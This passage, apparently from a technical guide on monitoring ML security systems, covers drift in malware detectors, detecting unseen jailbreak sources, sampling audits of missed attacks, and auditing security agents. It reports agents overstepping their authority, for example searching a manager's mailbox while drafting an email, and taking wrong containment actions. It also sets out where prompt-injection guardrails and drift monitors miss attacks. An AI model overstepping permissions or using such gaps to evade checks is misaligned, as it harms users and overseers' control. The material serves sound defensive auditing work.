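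*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend. It rejects a prediction when the new example fits poorly with past examples of the predicted class. With Drebin, the linear Android detector from the previous section, a poor fit means that an app lies close to the decision boundary. Suppose Drebin classifies a new app as malicious, and 30 of 1,000 known malicious apps lie at least as close to the boundary. The app's p-value is then 0.03. If the threshold for the malicious class is 0.10, Transcendent rejects the prediction and sends the app to an analyst.

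The researchers chose Transcendent's threshold for each class using labelled past data, aiming for the highest F1 on accepted apps while rejecting under 15% of apps. Transcendent then needs no labels for live apps. Trained on TESSERACT apps from 2014 and tested on those from the next 48 months, its best version scored an area under time of 0.95 on accepted apps, compared with 0.48 without rejection. Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities raised the score only from 0.46 to 0.53.

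In two other versions, the F1 on rejected apps was zero, so Drebin would have caught none of the malware among them. Some rejections may still have been wrong, because F1 doesn't count harmless apps that the classifier labels correctly. Rejections averaged 26 a day, above the roughly 20 allowed for in the calibration, and rose each year. Barbero and colleagues treat a rising rejection rate as a sign that the classifier is getting worse.

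### Are the unfamiliar cases the wrong ones?

Such systems are most useful if unfamiliar or uncertain predictions are wrong more often than the rest. Herzog and colleagues tested this with AURORA, their framework for evaluating confidence scores, on the Hypercube apps from the previous section. They trained classifiers on apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 new labels, and evaluated 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score over the 30 months ending in December 2024.

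The table shows six of them. HCC is a neural classifier whose "pseudo-loss" compares an app with its nearest training examples. The second column gives the share of a month's errors that fall among the 400 most uncertain apps; random selection would find 11.7%. The third gives the probability that a wrong prediction is more uncertain than a right one (chance is 0.5). The last gives the change in F1, in percentage points, after the system sets uncertain cases aside.

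| Classifier and score | Errors found in 400 apps | Ranking, first → last six months | Change in F1 on accepted apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADE, distance | 18.0% | 0.56 → 0.51 | +4.2 |
| CADE, softmax | 21.4% | 0.54 → 0.59 | −35.5 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 17.2% | 0.62 → 0.48 | +4.1 |
| HCC, softmax | 27.4% | 0.64 → 0.65 | −13.3 |
| DeepDrebin, softmax | 30.3% | 0.72 → 0.65 | −7.4 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent | 26.7% | 0.71 → 0.61 | +7.0 |

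The best of the 16 rankings found only 30.6% of the errors, and 13 became worse over time. Among the 1% of apps that CADE's distance measure rated most familiar, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, about twice the average error rate. Much of the malware that the classifier missed lay at ordinary distances from the class centres.

For both CADE and HCC, softmax ranked errors in the same predictions better than the specialised score did. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results, because they tested whether CADE could recognise a new family, whereas AURORA tests whether a score can find errors. A classifier can label an unfamiliar app correctly and misclassify one that looks familiar. Softmax also comes from the deployed classifier, so it reflects what that classifier relies on. CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier, and *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection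 and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) identifies this separation as a possible problem when drift affects one particular model. Herzog and colleagues used an adapted version of CADE, so their figures may not hold for the original.

The specialised scores do better in the last column. Softmax often marks borderline detections as uncertain, and setting them aside removes correctly detected malware from the accepted apps. An analyst who reviews the apps that were set aside can still recover these detections. Softmax may therefore be reasonable for ordering a review queue but poor for deciding which predictions a security agent should act on by itself.

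Thresholds set without labels also drifted. At the start of each month, Herzog and colleagues chose the threshold that would have sent 400 apps a month to analysts over the previous six months. CADE with softmax then sent about twice as many as planned. But 13 of the 16 pairings sent fewer than planned, and for 12 of those the shortfall grew over time, so a shrinking review queue is not evidence that the classifier is improving.

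### Watching a classifier's rules

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) measured drift by how much a classifier's rules change when it learns from newer data. They used the six largest families in EMBER2024, a dataset of Windows malware. For each two-month window, they trained a small decision tree on ten features, converted it into rules, and calculated how heavily the rules relied on each feature. If two of a rule's four conditions test the same feature, the rule adds 0.5 to that feature's weight. The drift measure is the correlation between the feature weights of consecutive windows.

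The researchers then checked whether this measure correlated with the change in accuracy in the next window. For trees that separated two similar malware families, the correlation averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.81 across the six families. On the same task, the correlation for Transcendent's rejection rate averaged 0.23 in one version and −0.08 in another.

Results were less consistent for trees that separated malware from harmless programs, a task closer to what a deployed detector does. One measure of rule change had a correlation of 0.8 with the change in accuracy for the wacatac family and −0.85 for cosmu, so the same value would suggest opposite outcomes for the two families. With two-week windows, the best average correlation was 0.11. The method also needs labelled samples from each window to train the trees, although nobody has to check the deployed system's own decisions.

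### Detecting a new source of jailbreaks

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents Persist-3, which is designed to detect when attackers have begun to use a method that a guardrail has not encountered. Persist-3 uses the protected language model's internal representation of each prompt to calculate a p-value against every known source of attacks, much as Transcendent does for a class. It treats −log p as evidence against that source and averages it over the last ten prompts. The smallest average belongs to the known source that fits best, and Persist-3 raises an alarm if that average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

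An invented example with two known sources, A and B, and a threshold of 2 shows how this works and where it fails:

| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| All from a new source unlike A or B | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| All from a new source similar to A | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

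Persist-3 correctly raises an alarm for the new source that resembles neither A nor B, but misses the new source that is similar to A. It also raises an alarm when the attacker switches from A to B, although the guardrail already knows both. As prompts from B replace those from A, the smaller value is above 2 for three prompts in a row, when the window holds four, five and six prompts from B.

Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3 with eleven attack methods and four language models, leaving one source out each time. Each 1,000-prompt stream switched to the unseen source at prompt 501. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unseen sources. It raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and it raised alarms in 0.6% of streams that switched between known sources. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but earlier attacks affect its decisions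 for longer than they affect Persist-3's, which depend only on the last 12 prompts. As in the example, the unseen sources closest to a known one were the hardest to detect, with a correlation of 0.98 between separation and detection rate.

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks through Prompt Guard 2, an existing guardrail. By itself, it blocked 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3, which sends every prompt after an alarm to stricter review, raised this to 37.4%, assuming the review stops the harmful response. It also escalated an extra 12.1% of prompts.

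These streams contained only attack prompts. On ordinary traffic, an operator would first have to separate suspected attacks from harmless conversation, which may also look unlike any known attack.

### Harmless alarms and silent failures

The detector from the first section catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events. Suppose it receives 100,000 events a day, of which 20 are attacks, and the company then moves its staff to a new video-call program, raising the share of video traffic from 2% to 15%. A test on the inputs correctly detects the change and raises an alarm, but the detector still catches 19 of the 20 attacks and its false positive rate hasn't changed.

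Some months later, intruders change their tools so that their traffic resembles backups, and the detector misses all 20 attacks. Only one event in 5,000 has changed. About one in a hundred random batches of 50 events contains an attack, so a batch test is very unlikely to detect the change. The number of events the detector flags falls from about 1,019 a day to 1,000, well within the usual random variation of about 32.

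Testing flagged events separately from the rest would help somewhat, because attacks were 1.9% of flagged events and only 0.02% of all events. Testing each customer or data source separately has a similar advantage, but each test adds false alarms. No test on the inputs can detect a change that doesn't alter them, such as the Nmap ban described earlier. *Learn to Adapt* warns that attackers can also try to avoid drift alarms.

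An alarm therefore justifies an audit, not automatic retraining. The operator should first look for an ordinary cause, such as a new software version, a broken data feed or a new customer, and then label a sample of recent cases to check whether errors have increased. If the system retrains itself at every alarm, it may learn from corrupted data or from its own mistakes. Barbero and colleagues observed this with DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself on its own predictions. Its performance held up for most of a two-year test but deteriorated in the last four months, when it was learning from poor labels. Regular audits also have to continue when there are no alarms, because detection can fail without triggering the drift monitor.

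## Auditing error rates on live traffic

To estimate how many attacks a system is missing, the operator has people label a representative sample of recent events and calculates the error rates from their labels. A sample chosen by active learning is not representative, because active learning favours events likely to improve the model.

Suppose a detector processes 1,000,000 events in a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. It catches 900 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms, so it flags 10,890 events and passes 989,110, including the 100 attacks it missed. Its false negative rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 1%. The operator, however, knows only how many events the detector flagged, and can label 3,000 events.

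### Deciding what to count

The population should be every event that reached the system in a stated period, judged by the policy in force at the time. To audit misses, the operator has to store the events that the system passed as well as its alarms, with enough context for an analyst to judge them later.

The error rate also depends on the unit counted. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube can measure harmful videos as a share of uploads or of views. Similarly, if a detector misses a phishing email sent to 500 employees, the security team can count 500 missed messages or one missed campaign. Counting messages measures how exposed the staff were, while counting campaigns measures how many different attacks the detector failed to recognise.

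### Sampling flagged and unflagged events separately

A random sample of 3,000 events from the whole month would contain about three attacks, and probably no missed ones. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why random sampling is so inefficient for recall. The number of labels needed is about

N = R(1 − R) / (w² · ε)

where R is the recall, ε is the share of events that are attacks, and w is the standard error the operator will accept. With a recall of 0.9, one attack per 1,000 events and a standard error of three percentage points, N is 100,000. If attacks were ten times rarer, it would be a million. Estimating accuracy with the same standard error would take only 11 labels, but accuracy reveals almost nothing about missed attacks.

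Sampling flagged and unflagged events separately gives analysts a useful estimate of precision, but not of how many attacks are missed. They would find about 83 attacks in a sample of 1,000 flagged events, but a random sample of 1,000 unflagged events would contain an average of only about 0.1 missed attacks.

The operator can do better by using the detector's scores. In this example, 80 of the 100 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged events with the highest scores, just below the threshold. The operator draws 1,000 events at random from each of three groups and multiplies each result by the number of events that one label represents:

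| Group | Events | Attacks found in 1,000 labels | Events per label | Estimated attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 83 | 10.9 | 904 | about 730–1,110 |
| Highest-scoring unflagged | 10,000 | 8 | 10 | 80 | about 35–158 |
| Other unflagged | 979,110 | 0 | 979 | 0 | 0 to almost 3,000 |

The estimated false positive rate is 1.0%, with an interval of only about 0.98% to 1.02%. The estimated false negative rate is 80 / (904 + 80), or 8%, which is close to the true 10%. But the third group makes this figure very uncertain. If 0.3% of its 979,110 events were attacks, there would be almost 3,000 missed attacks, yet a sample of 1,000 events would still contain none about 5% of the time. Adding the upper limits on misses for both unflagged groups gives a false negative rate of about 77%. To bring the limit for the third group down to 100 misses, the analysts would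 have to label about 29,000 of its events and find no attacks.

That group actually contains 20 misses. About 98% of such audits would find none of them, and most of the others would find one and add 979 to the estimate. The operator should therefore report each group separately. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams edit detection rules to silence false alarms, does this in checking its own classifier. It samples 15 items from each of four groups that the classifier had rejected, which range from 73 to 5,861 items, and gives an interval for each group because a combined interval would suggest too much precision.

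The textbook interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) fails with so few attacks. It gives 25 to 135 for the second group and exactly zero for the third. Liu found the same problem at YouTube, where a stratified version of the Wilson interval worked better. The table uses exact binomial limits for the unflagged groups, with a one-sided limit where the analysts found no attacks.

One month's audit may also fail to detect a large change. If the misses just below the threshold doubled to 160 a month, the analysts would find about 16. The interval for the monthly total would then be 91 to 260, which overlaps the earlier one. Pooling four months at the original rate would give about 32 finds and narrow the interval to 55 to 113 misses a month, but the operator would learn of any change later.

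### Choosing where to spend the labels

Liu derives a rule that minimizes the expected error in the total by sampling events in proportion to the square root of the attack rate at their score. Under this rule, the operator would sample the highest-scoring unflagged events about 20 times as densely as the rest. The equal split in the table samples them 98 times as densely, which gives a better estimate for that group and a worse one for the lower-scoring events.

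The rule also requires attack rates, which the operator can only estimate from past audits. If those audits found no attacks at low scores, an operator who followed the rule literally would stop sampling there, and attackers may move to those scores. Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample from all traffic regardless of score. With a 10% share, no event is weighted more than ten times as heavily as it would be in a simple random sample.

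*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines grouping with score-based sampling inside each group. Each label's weight then depends on how likely the event was to be drawn. On a private dataset of 342,035 cases with a 0.44% error rate, 500 labels gave a mean squared error 6.3 times lower than random sampling did, compared with 2.6 times lower for grouping alone and 4.2 times lower for score-based sampling alone. With 2,500 labels, the combination was no better than score-based sampling alone. On a small medical dataset, score-based sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly.

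These gains apply to the overall error rate. In the running example, 9,990 of the 10,090 errors are false alarms, so a precise overall rate could still hide a large change in misses. An operator who adopts the method should apply it separately to the unflagged events.

Pinterest has used score-based sampling every day for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that the risk scores affect only each item's chance of being sampled and are never used as labels. The resulting estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. A security team that counts reported incidents may likewise misjudge what it is missing.

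### Labelling without the model's verdict

The operator should shuffle the three groups together and hide the detector's verdict and score from the labellers, who might otherwise defer to them. Analysts' verdicts from the normal alarm queue are a poor substitute because the analysts know the detector flagged every case.

Human labellers can also be wrong. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses an automated evaluator to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. The evaluator disagreed with human labels on 84 responses, which reviewers then relabelled without seeing either verdict. The evaluator had apparently missed 74 successful jailbreaks, but the reviewers judged that 16 of these had failed. They also judged that 2 of its 10 apparent false alarms were successful jailbreaks. Relabelling only the disagreements can only lower the measured error rate, because cases where the evaluator and the first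 labeller made the same mistake are never checked. A fair check also relabels some cases on which they agreed.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), the reference labels matched human labels on 92% of items in one safety dataset and 93% in another. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.84 for the first and 0.77 for the second, so higher raw agreement didn't mean more reliable labels.

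Small labelling errors matter most when attacks are rare. Dobi and colleagues give the relationship

measured rate = r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

where θ is the true attack rate, r is the share of attacks that the labeller recognises, and f is the share of harmless events that the labeller wrongly calls attacks. If θ and f are both 0.1% and r is 0.9, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true one. When r and f are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate:

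θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the running example, a labeller with f = 0.1% would wrongly mark about one of the 1,000 events from the largest group as an attack. That single mistake would add 979 supposed misses, almost ten times the real total. The correction helps little here because the true rate in that group is about 0.002%, and the operator would have to know f far more precisely than that. Having a second expert check every unflagged event labelled as an attack is more practical. Pinterest does something similar after an unusual rise, sending experts the items that most influence the estimate.

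Pinterest uses a language model to label events, but relies on the resulting figures only if the model's labels match the majority vote of three people closely enough. The model costs less than a tenth as much as human review, which makes labelling 29,000 events a month more realistic. However, it may miss the same attacks as the guardrail it is checking, so people still need to label part of the sample.

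### Late, changing and missing labels

Confirming an attack often takes longer than dismissing a harmless event. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 labels for the highest-scoring unflagged events are open, and the other 900 include six attacks. Ignoring the open cases gives an estimate of 67 missed attacks. If two of the open cases prove to be attacks, the estimate rises to 80. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing. Teams that review high scores first will also have more open cases at low scores, so the operator should calculate the rate within each score group from the cases labelled there.

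Antivirus verdicts continue to change for years. Haque and colleagues compared old and current results and found that 91% of the malware from 2013 is now flagged by more engines than before, while 48% of the malware from 2017 is flagged by fewer. They left out apps first labelled harmless, but those are the apps that could reveal more misses if their labels changed.

Labels also depend on how many antivirus engines must flag a file before it counts as malware. Raising that number from four to ten would remove 58% of the malware from Kan and colleagues' dataset. They report that about 9% of the apps in the AndroZoo archive fall between their definitions of harmless and malicious. An audit can calculate the error rates twice, counting these doubtful cases first as harmless and then as attacks. The operator should also recheck both suspected malware and files that first looked harmless after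 a fixed delay, such as 90 days.

If the system blocked a file or prompt but stored a copy, an analyst can still inspect it or run it in an isolated environment, although some malware behaves differently there. A blocked login or network connection is harder to judge, because whether the block was correct may depend on what the user would have done next. For a security agent that takes several steps, the analyst needs the whole sequence of actions.

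The operator could let a small random share of blocked events through under close observation. In the running example, a 1% share is 109 events, including about nine real attacks, and would estimate precision with an interval of about 4% to 15%. Labelling 1,000 stored copies gives a narrower interval of 7% to 10% and exposes nobody to attack. Letting events through also helps an attacker who can retry, because 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Making one random decision per source, instead of one per attempt, reduces this risk if the attacker cannot easily change sources.

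Random release is therefore suitable only where the damage would be small and reversible. Excluding the most dangerous events makes it safer, but then nobody measures the false alarms among them. A safer method is to hold a random sample of blocked events for a person to review and release if harmless, though this delays the harmless ones. Randomly reviewing passed events can invade privacy, because 1,992 of the 2,000 unflagged events in the example are harmless, and many could be private emails or prompts.

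### Planting test attacks

The operator can also send known attacks through the live system and count how many it misses. If it misses 20 of 200, the estimated false negative rate is 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 15%. This interval is far narrower than the sampling audit can achieve, and the result is available the same day. A sudden rise in missed test attacks can also reveal a broken data feed. The operator can estimate r and f by planting known attacks and known harmless cases among the events sent to labellers.

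The interval applies only to attacks like those planted. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, the guardrail from the previous section, on several types of attack. The larger version missed 1% of jailbreaks but 69% of "hijack" instructions hidden in documents. These instructions, such as an order to answer in emoji, change the model's task but contain nothing harmful. An operator who had planted only jailbreaks would have reported almost perfect detection.

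Planted attacks also have to take a realistic form. Biswas discarded an early measurement because it used the malicious instructions without the documents that would carry them in practice. Another early measurement counted harmless requests, such as one for a book recommendation, as missed attacks.

Variants of known attacks make the test harder, but the operator should check that they still work. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections as ordinary prose, which raised the miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model from 59% to 99%. But the share of injections that succeeded against a small target model fell from 38% to 15%, which means many of the new misses were harmless. The operator should also give planted attacks harmless payloads, and tag them to keep them out of the real attack counts and the training data.

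### When a detector is confidently wrong

Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then kept that threshold for every other test. Three of the detectors were trained classifiers, and the fourth was a general language model asked to judge whether a text contained an injection. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed and how well it ranked hijack instructions above harmless texts (AUC).

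| Detector | Jailbreaks | Harmful instructions in documents | Hijack instructions in documents | AUC, hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 14% | 65% | 69% | 0.42 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1% | 22% | 69% | 0.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 8% | 90% | 97% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 8% | 47% | 81% | 0.91 |

The three classifiers gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of about 0.001 to 0.007. Biswas measures confidence in these misses as one minus that probability, which gives at least 0.99 for all three. The probabilities were low partly because any missed attack must score below the classifier's threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But the averages were well below the thresholds, so the misses were not borderline cases.

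A system that sends only uncertain cases to analysts would therefore pass most of these attacks without review. The attacks missed by ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 succeeded against two target models about as often as the attacks those detectors caught.

An ordinary calibration check may not reveal the problem. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the events it scores at 0.2 are attacks. On harmful instructions in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of only 0.062 over all texts, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The first figure is low because 778 of the 838 texts were harmless and mostly had low scores. In the running example, 100 confident misses among 1,000,000 events could add at most 0.0001 to the overall error. The second figure is the average distance of the attacks' scores from 1, so even a well-calibrated detector would not reach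 zero on ambiguous attacks. The detector's scores were useful for ranking but not as probabilities, and it still caught 78% of these attacks because its threshold was so low.

Score-based sampling also depends on how well the detector ranks attacks above harmless events. An attack with a score near zero can still be among the highest-scoring unflagged events if harmless events score even lower. With an AUC near 0.5, however, the scores barely separate attacks from harmless texts. If the 100 misses in the running example were spread evenly over the unflagged events, the 10,000 with the highest scores would contain only one, and an operator who labeled 1,000 of those would usually find no attacks. The operator can reduce this risk by also sampling from groups defined without the detector's score, such as events from new sources or events that a different detector flags, while still sampling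 some events from all traffic.

### A good ranking can hide a poor threshold

A high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at the threshold in use. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUC is then 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors, including MTK, which compares a language model's internal representation of a prompt with those of 1,600 stored examples. For jailbreaks that add a specially chosen suffix to the request, MTK's AUC was 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3. But with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from real users, it caught 11.4% of these attacks on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3. With a 1% limit on false alarms, none of the detectors that use a model's internal signals caught more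 than 42% of attacks, averaged over twelve types.

Error rates also depended on which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on a curated collection of instructions, the false positive rate on real users' prompts was 12% to 27%, depending on the language model, instead of the intended 5%. On Llama-2, that threshold caught 97% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate of 24%. Resetting it on real users' prompts lowered the false positive rate to 5%, but detection fell to 57%.

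Audits should measure the rates of missed attacks and false alarms at the live threshold, by attack type where there are enough cases. These rates can also help show whether moving the threshold would help. Qwen2.5-7B missed 81% of hijack instructions but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold could catch more attacks while keeping false alarms within the 1% limit. Biswas reset the thresholds of the three trained classifiers to flag 1% of the harmless documents, and they still missed at least 96% of the hijack instructions, so those detectors need better training or different inputs.

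The labels from the running example can inform the same decision. If the operator lowered the threshold to include the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged events, the detector would catch an estimated 80 more attacks and raise about 9,920 more false alarms. Analysts would have to review 20,890 alarms a month instead of 10,890. If a security agent responded to the alarms instead, it would act against almost twice as many harmless events.

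## Auditing what an agent does

A classifier's error rates do not measure how much harm a security agent causes, because the harm depends on what the agent does and to which machine. For example, a hypothetical agent responds to intrusions by isolating machines from the network. Each incident involves one compromised machine, and the operator reviews 100 incidents at release and another 100 six months later.

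| | At release | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines isolated | 90 | 90 |
| Compromised machines missed | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy machines isolated | 2 | 8 |
| All isolations | 92 | 98 |
| Share of isolations that are right | 97.8% | 91.8% |

The containment rate, the share of compromised machines that the agent isolates, is 90% both times, but the agent now isolates four times as many healthy machines. Total isolations rise by only 6.5%, so a monitor of action rates might not raise an alarm. The change would also be hard to see in an ordinary false positive rate, which rises from 0.0004% to 0.0016%, because 100 incidents on a network of 5,000 machines give the agent about 500,000 chances to isolate a healthy one.

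The operator should count wrong actions per incident and record which system each one affected, since isolating a payroll server does more damage than isolating a spare laptop. The count needs more than 100 incidents per period, because with only 100, a rise from 2 wrong actions to 8 could still be chance.

*OpenSec* (2026) found a similar gap when it tested incident-response agents built on four frontier models. The GPT-5.2 agent took containment action in all 40 test incidents, but in 33 of them at least one action was wrong. Only 37.5% of its containment actions came after it had fetched trusted evidence about the target. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, so a detection score would not have revealed the problem.

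### Changed behaviour with the same weights

An agent's behaviour can change while its model's weights stay the same, because behaviour also depends on the agent's prompt, memory, tools and permissions.

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

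- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks.
- On March 26, it released a caching change with a bug. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) that limited text between tool calls to 25 words.

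Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Because each change reached different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, the company could not reproduce the problems in its own tests. Engineers measured the damage from the new prompt line only when they removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop.

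InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first. Her method needed complete records of what the agent did and in what order, but no labels. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims.

Small prompt changes can have larger effects than this. In *CASPER* (2026), a study of regression testing, a prompt change that mainly reworded the instructions for submitting finished work lowered a coding agent's share of solved tasks from 56.4% to 50.6%. Another prompt change, with the same model, raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%.

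### Recording components and authority

To find such causes, the operator has to expand the version entry in the release baseline into a dated record of every component that can affect behaviour:

| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's exact version, reasoning effort and sampling settings |
| Prompt | The text of each version, or a hash if the text is confidential |
| Memory | Regular snapshots, and who or what can write to it |
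| Tools | The version and description of each tool, and what it can change |
| Authority | The scope of each credential, and which actions need human approval |
| Inputs | The log format and the code that parses it |
| Framework | The software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls |

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a machine-readable record of this kind. It uses "authority drift" for a change in what an agent can do or has permission to do, such as a new tool that can write files, a broader credential or the removal of an approval step. Dutta and Moharir's software compares two versions of the record and reports the differences. It identified all 33 random changes they made to the records of 13 open-source agents.

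That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the software only has to compare two structured files. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that it cannot find a change that nobody recorded. An operator can reduce the risk of missing such changes by comparing the record with permissions read directly from the systems that enforce them.

Changes by a model provider are easy to miss because they happen outside the organisation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that operators suspend an agent when its provider changes the model, discard the old behavioural baseline, and reinstate the agent only after it passes a new validation. Suspending a defender could leave a network unprotected, so it may be safer to require human approval for its actions during validation. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after any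 change to the model version or prompt templates, and after major updates to the documents the system consults. An upgrade that improves average performance can still get some answers wrong that the old model got right, as *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found for models that judge search results.

A list of permissions also doesn't show how an agent uses them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents exceed the authority a task gives them when no attacker is involved. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email also searched a manager's mailbox. Despite its name, authorization drift happens within a single task and doesn't require change over time.

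The researchers built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting unauthorised shortcut, and ran 13 models on them. The models that completed at least 90% of tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Most overstepping was unnecessary, since at least one model completed 86% of the tasks within bounds. Because the tasks were designed to tempt agents, these rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Some tasks may also be flawed. A person who checked 20 of them judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%.

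Agents can also score well on this test by doing very little. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but completed just 27% of tasks. When Cao and colleagues moved Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to a framework that separates planning from execution, its overstepping rate fell from 61% to 8%, but task success among the runs that stayed within bounds fell from 94% to 23%. An audit should therefore report the share of runs that both succeed and stay within bounds.

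### Replaying incidents to find the cause

A behavioural audit compares the current agent with its baseline on fixed scenarios:

1. Run the baseline agent several times on the same incidents to measure how much its behaviour varies by chance.
2. Run the current agent on those incidents and compare how often it takes each action, with what results.
3. Read the complete sequence of actions in the runs that differ.
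4. Change one component at a time until the cause is clear.

The scenarios should include past incidents, harmless activity that resembles an attack, and periods with no attack. Without the harmless cases, an agent that isolates everything would look excellent. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) also reruns an unchanged agent first, then tests a new model and then a new framework. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the operator cannot rerun it, so the recordings made at release are the only baseline.

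*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software for replaying part of an incident. The software records the input and output each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can then run some of these steps with new code while the software supplies the recorded outputs for the rest. In one incident, an agent misread a request to sell about $1,000 of stock as an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay reuses the model's mistaken output and runs the repaired trading tool to test whether the tool now blocks the order.

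For all six incidents in the benchmark, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. A comparison method that replayed every step from the record marked both versions as failing, because the repaired tool never ran. But all six incidents are short, and the benchmark replaces the model with a fixed simulation, so it does not show how well the tests work with a live model.

Replay also can't show what would have happened after the new agent acts differently from the recorded logs, for example by isolating a different machine. To test later steps, the operator needs a simulator or an isolated test network, where a live tool can't do real damage.

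A single log entry rarely explains an action, so auditors need to read whole sequences. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may delete a file because its user asked it to or because it followed instructions in a poisoned document. The paper's method starts from a suspicious item, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks whether the agent had permission and approval. This requires records of prompts, retrieved documents, memory changes and approvals as well as tool calls, and many agents don't keep them. Dutta and Moharir scored the open-source agents they studied on how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents, the highest-scoring group, averaged 35 out of 100.

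Suppose the component record for the agent in the first example shows three changes since release. The provider updated the model, the security team told the agent in its prompt to isolate machines when in doubt, and a new log format began to list connections separately from the programs that opened them. The operator replays 100 incidents on a test network, several times for each combination:

| Configuration | Healthy machines isolated |
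|---|---|
| Everything as at release | 2 |
| New model only | 2 |
| New prompt only | 3 |
| New log format only | 3 |
| All three changes | 8 |
| All three, but with the old model | 8 |
| All three, but with the old prompt | 3 |
| All three, but with the old log format | 3 |

Adding one change at a time to the old agent explains only two of the six extra mistakes. Undoing one change at a time in the current agent shows that most of the extra mistakes come from the new prompt and the new log format acting together. The new logs leave the agent less sure which end of a connection is compromised, and the new prompt instructs it to isolate machines when it is unsure. The operator can reverse the prompt change or restore the missing link in the logs, whereas retraining the model would address neither cause.

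### An audit of agents that learn from experience

Some agents change their own instructions by saving lessons from past tasks. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, audited three such methods in a simulated online bank. All three used the same model, Qwen 3.7 Flash, with fixed weights:

- SkillOpt edits a written skill document and adopts a new version only if it passes a validation test.
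- Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts reusable workflows from successful tasks.
- ReasoningBank saves lessons from both successes and failures, and retrieves those from the most similar past task.

A fourth agent, which learned nothing, served as the baseline.

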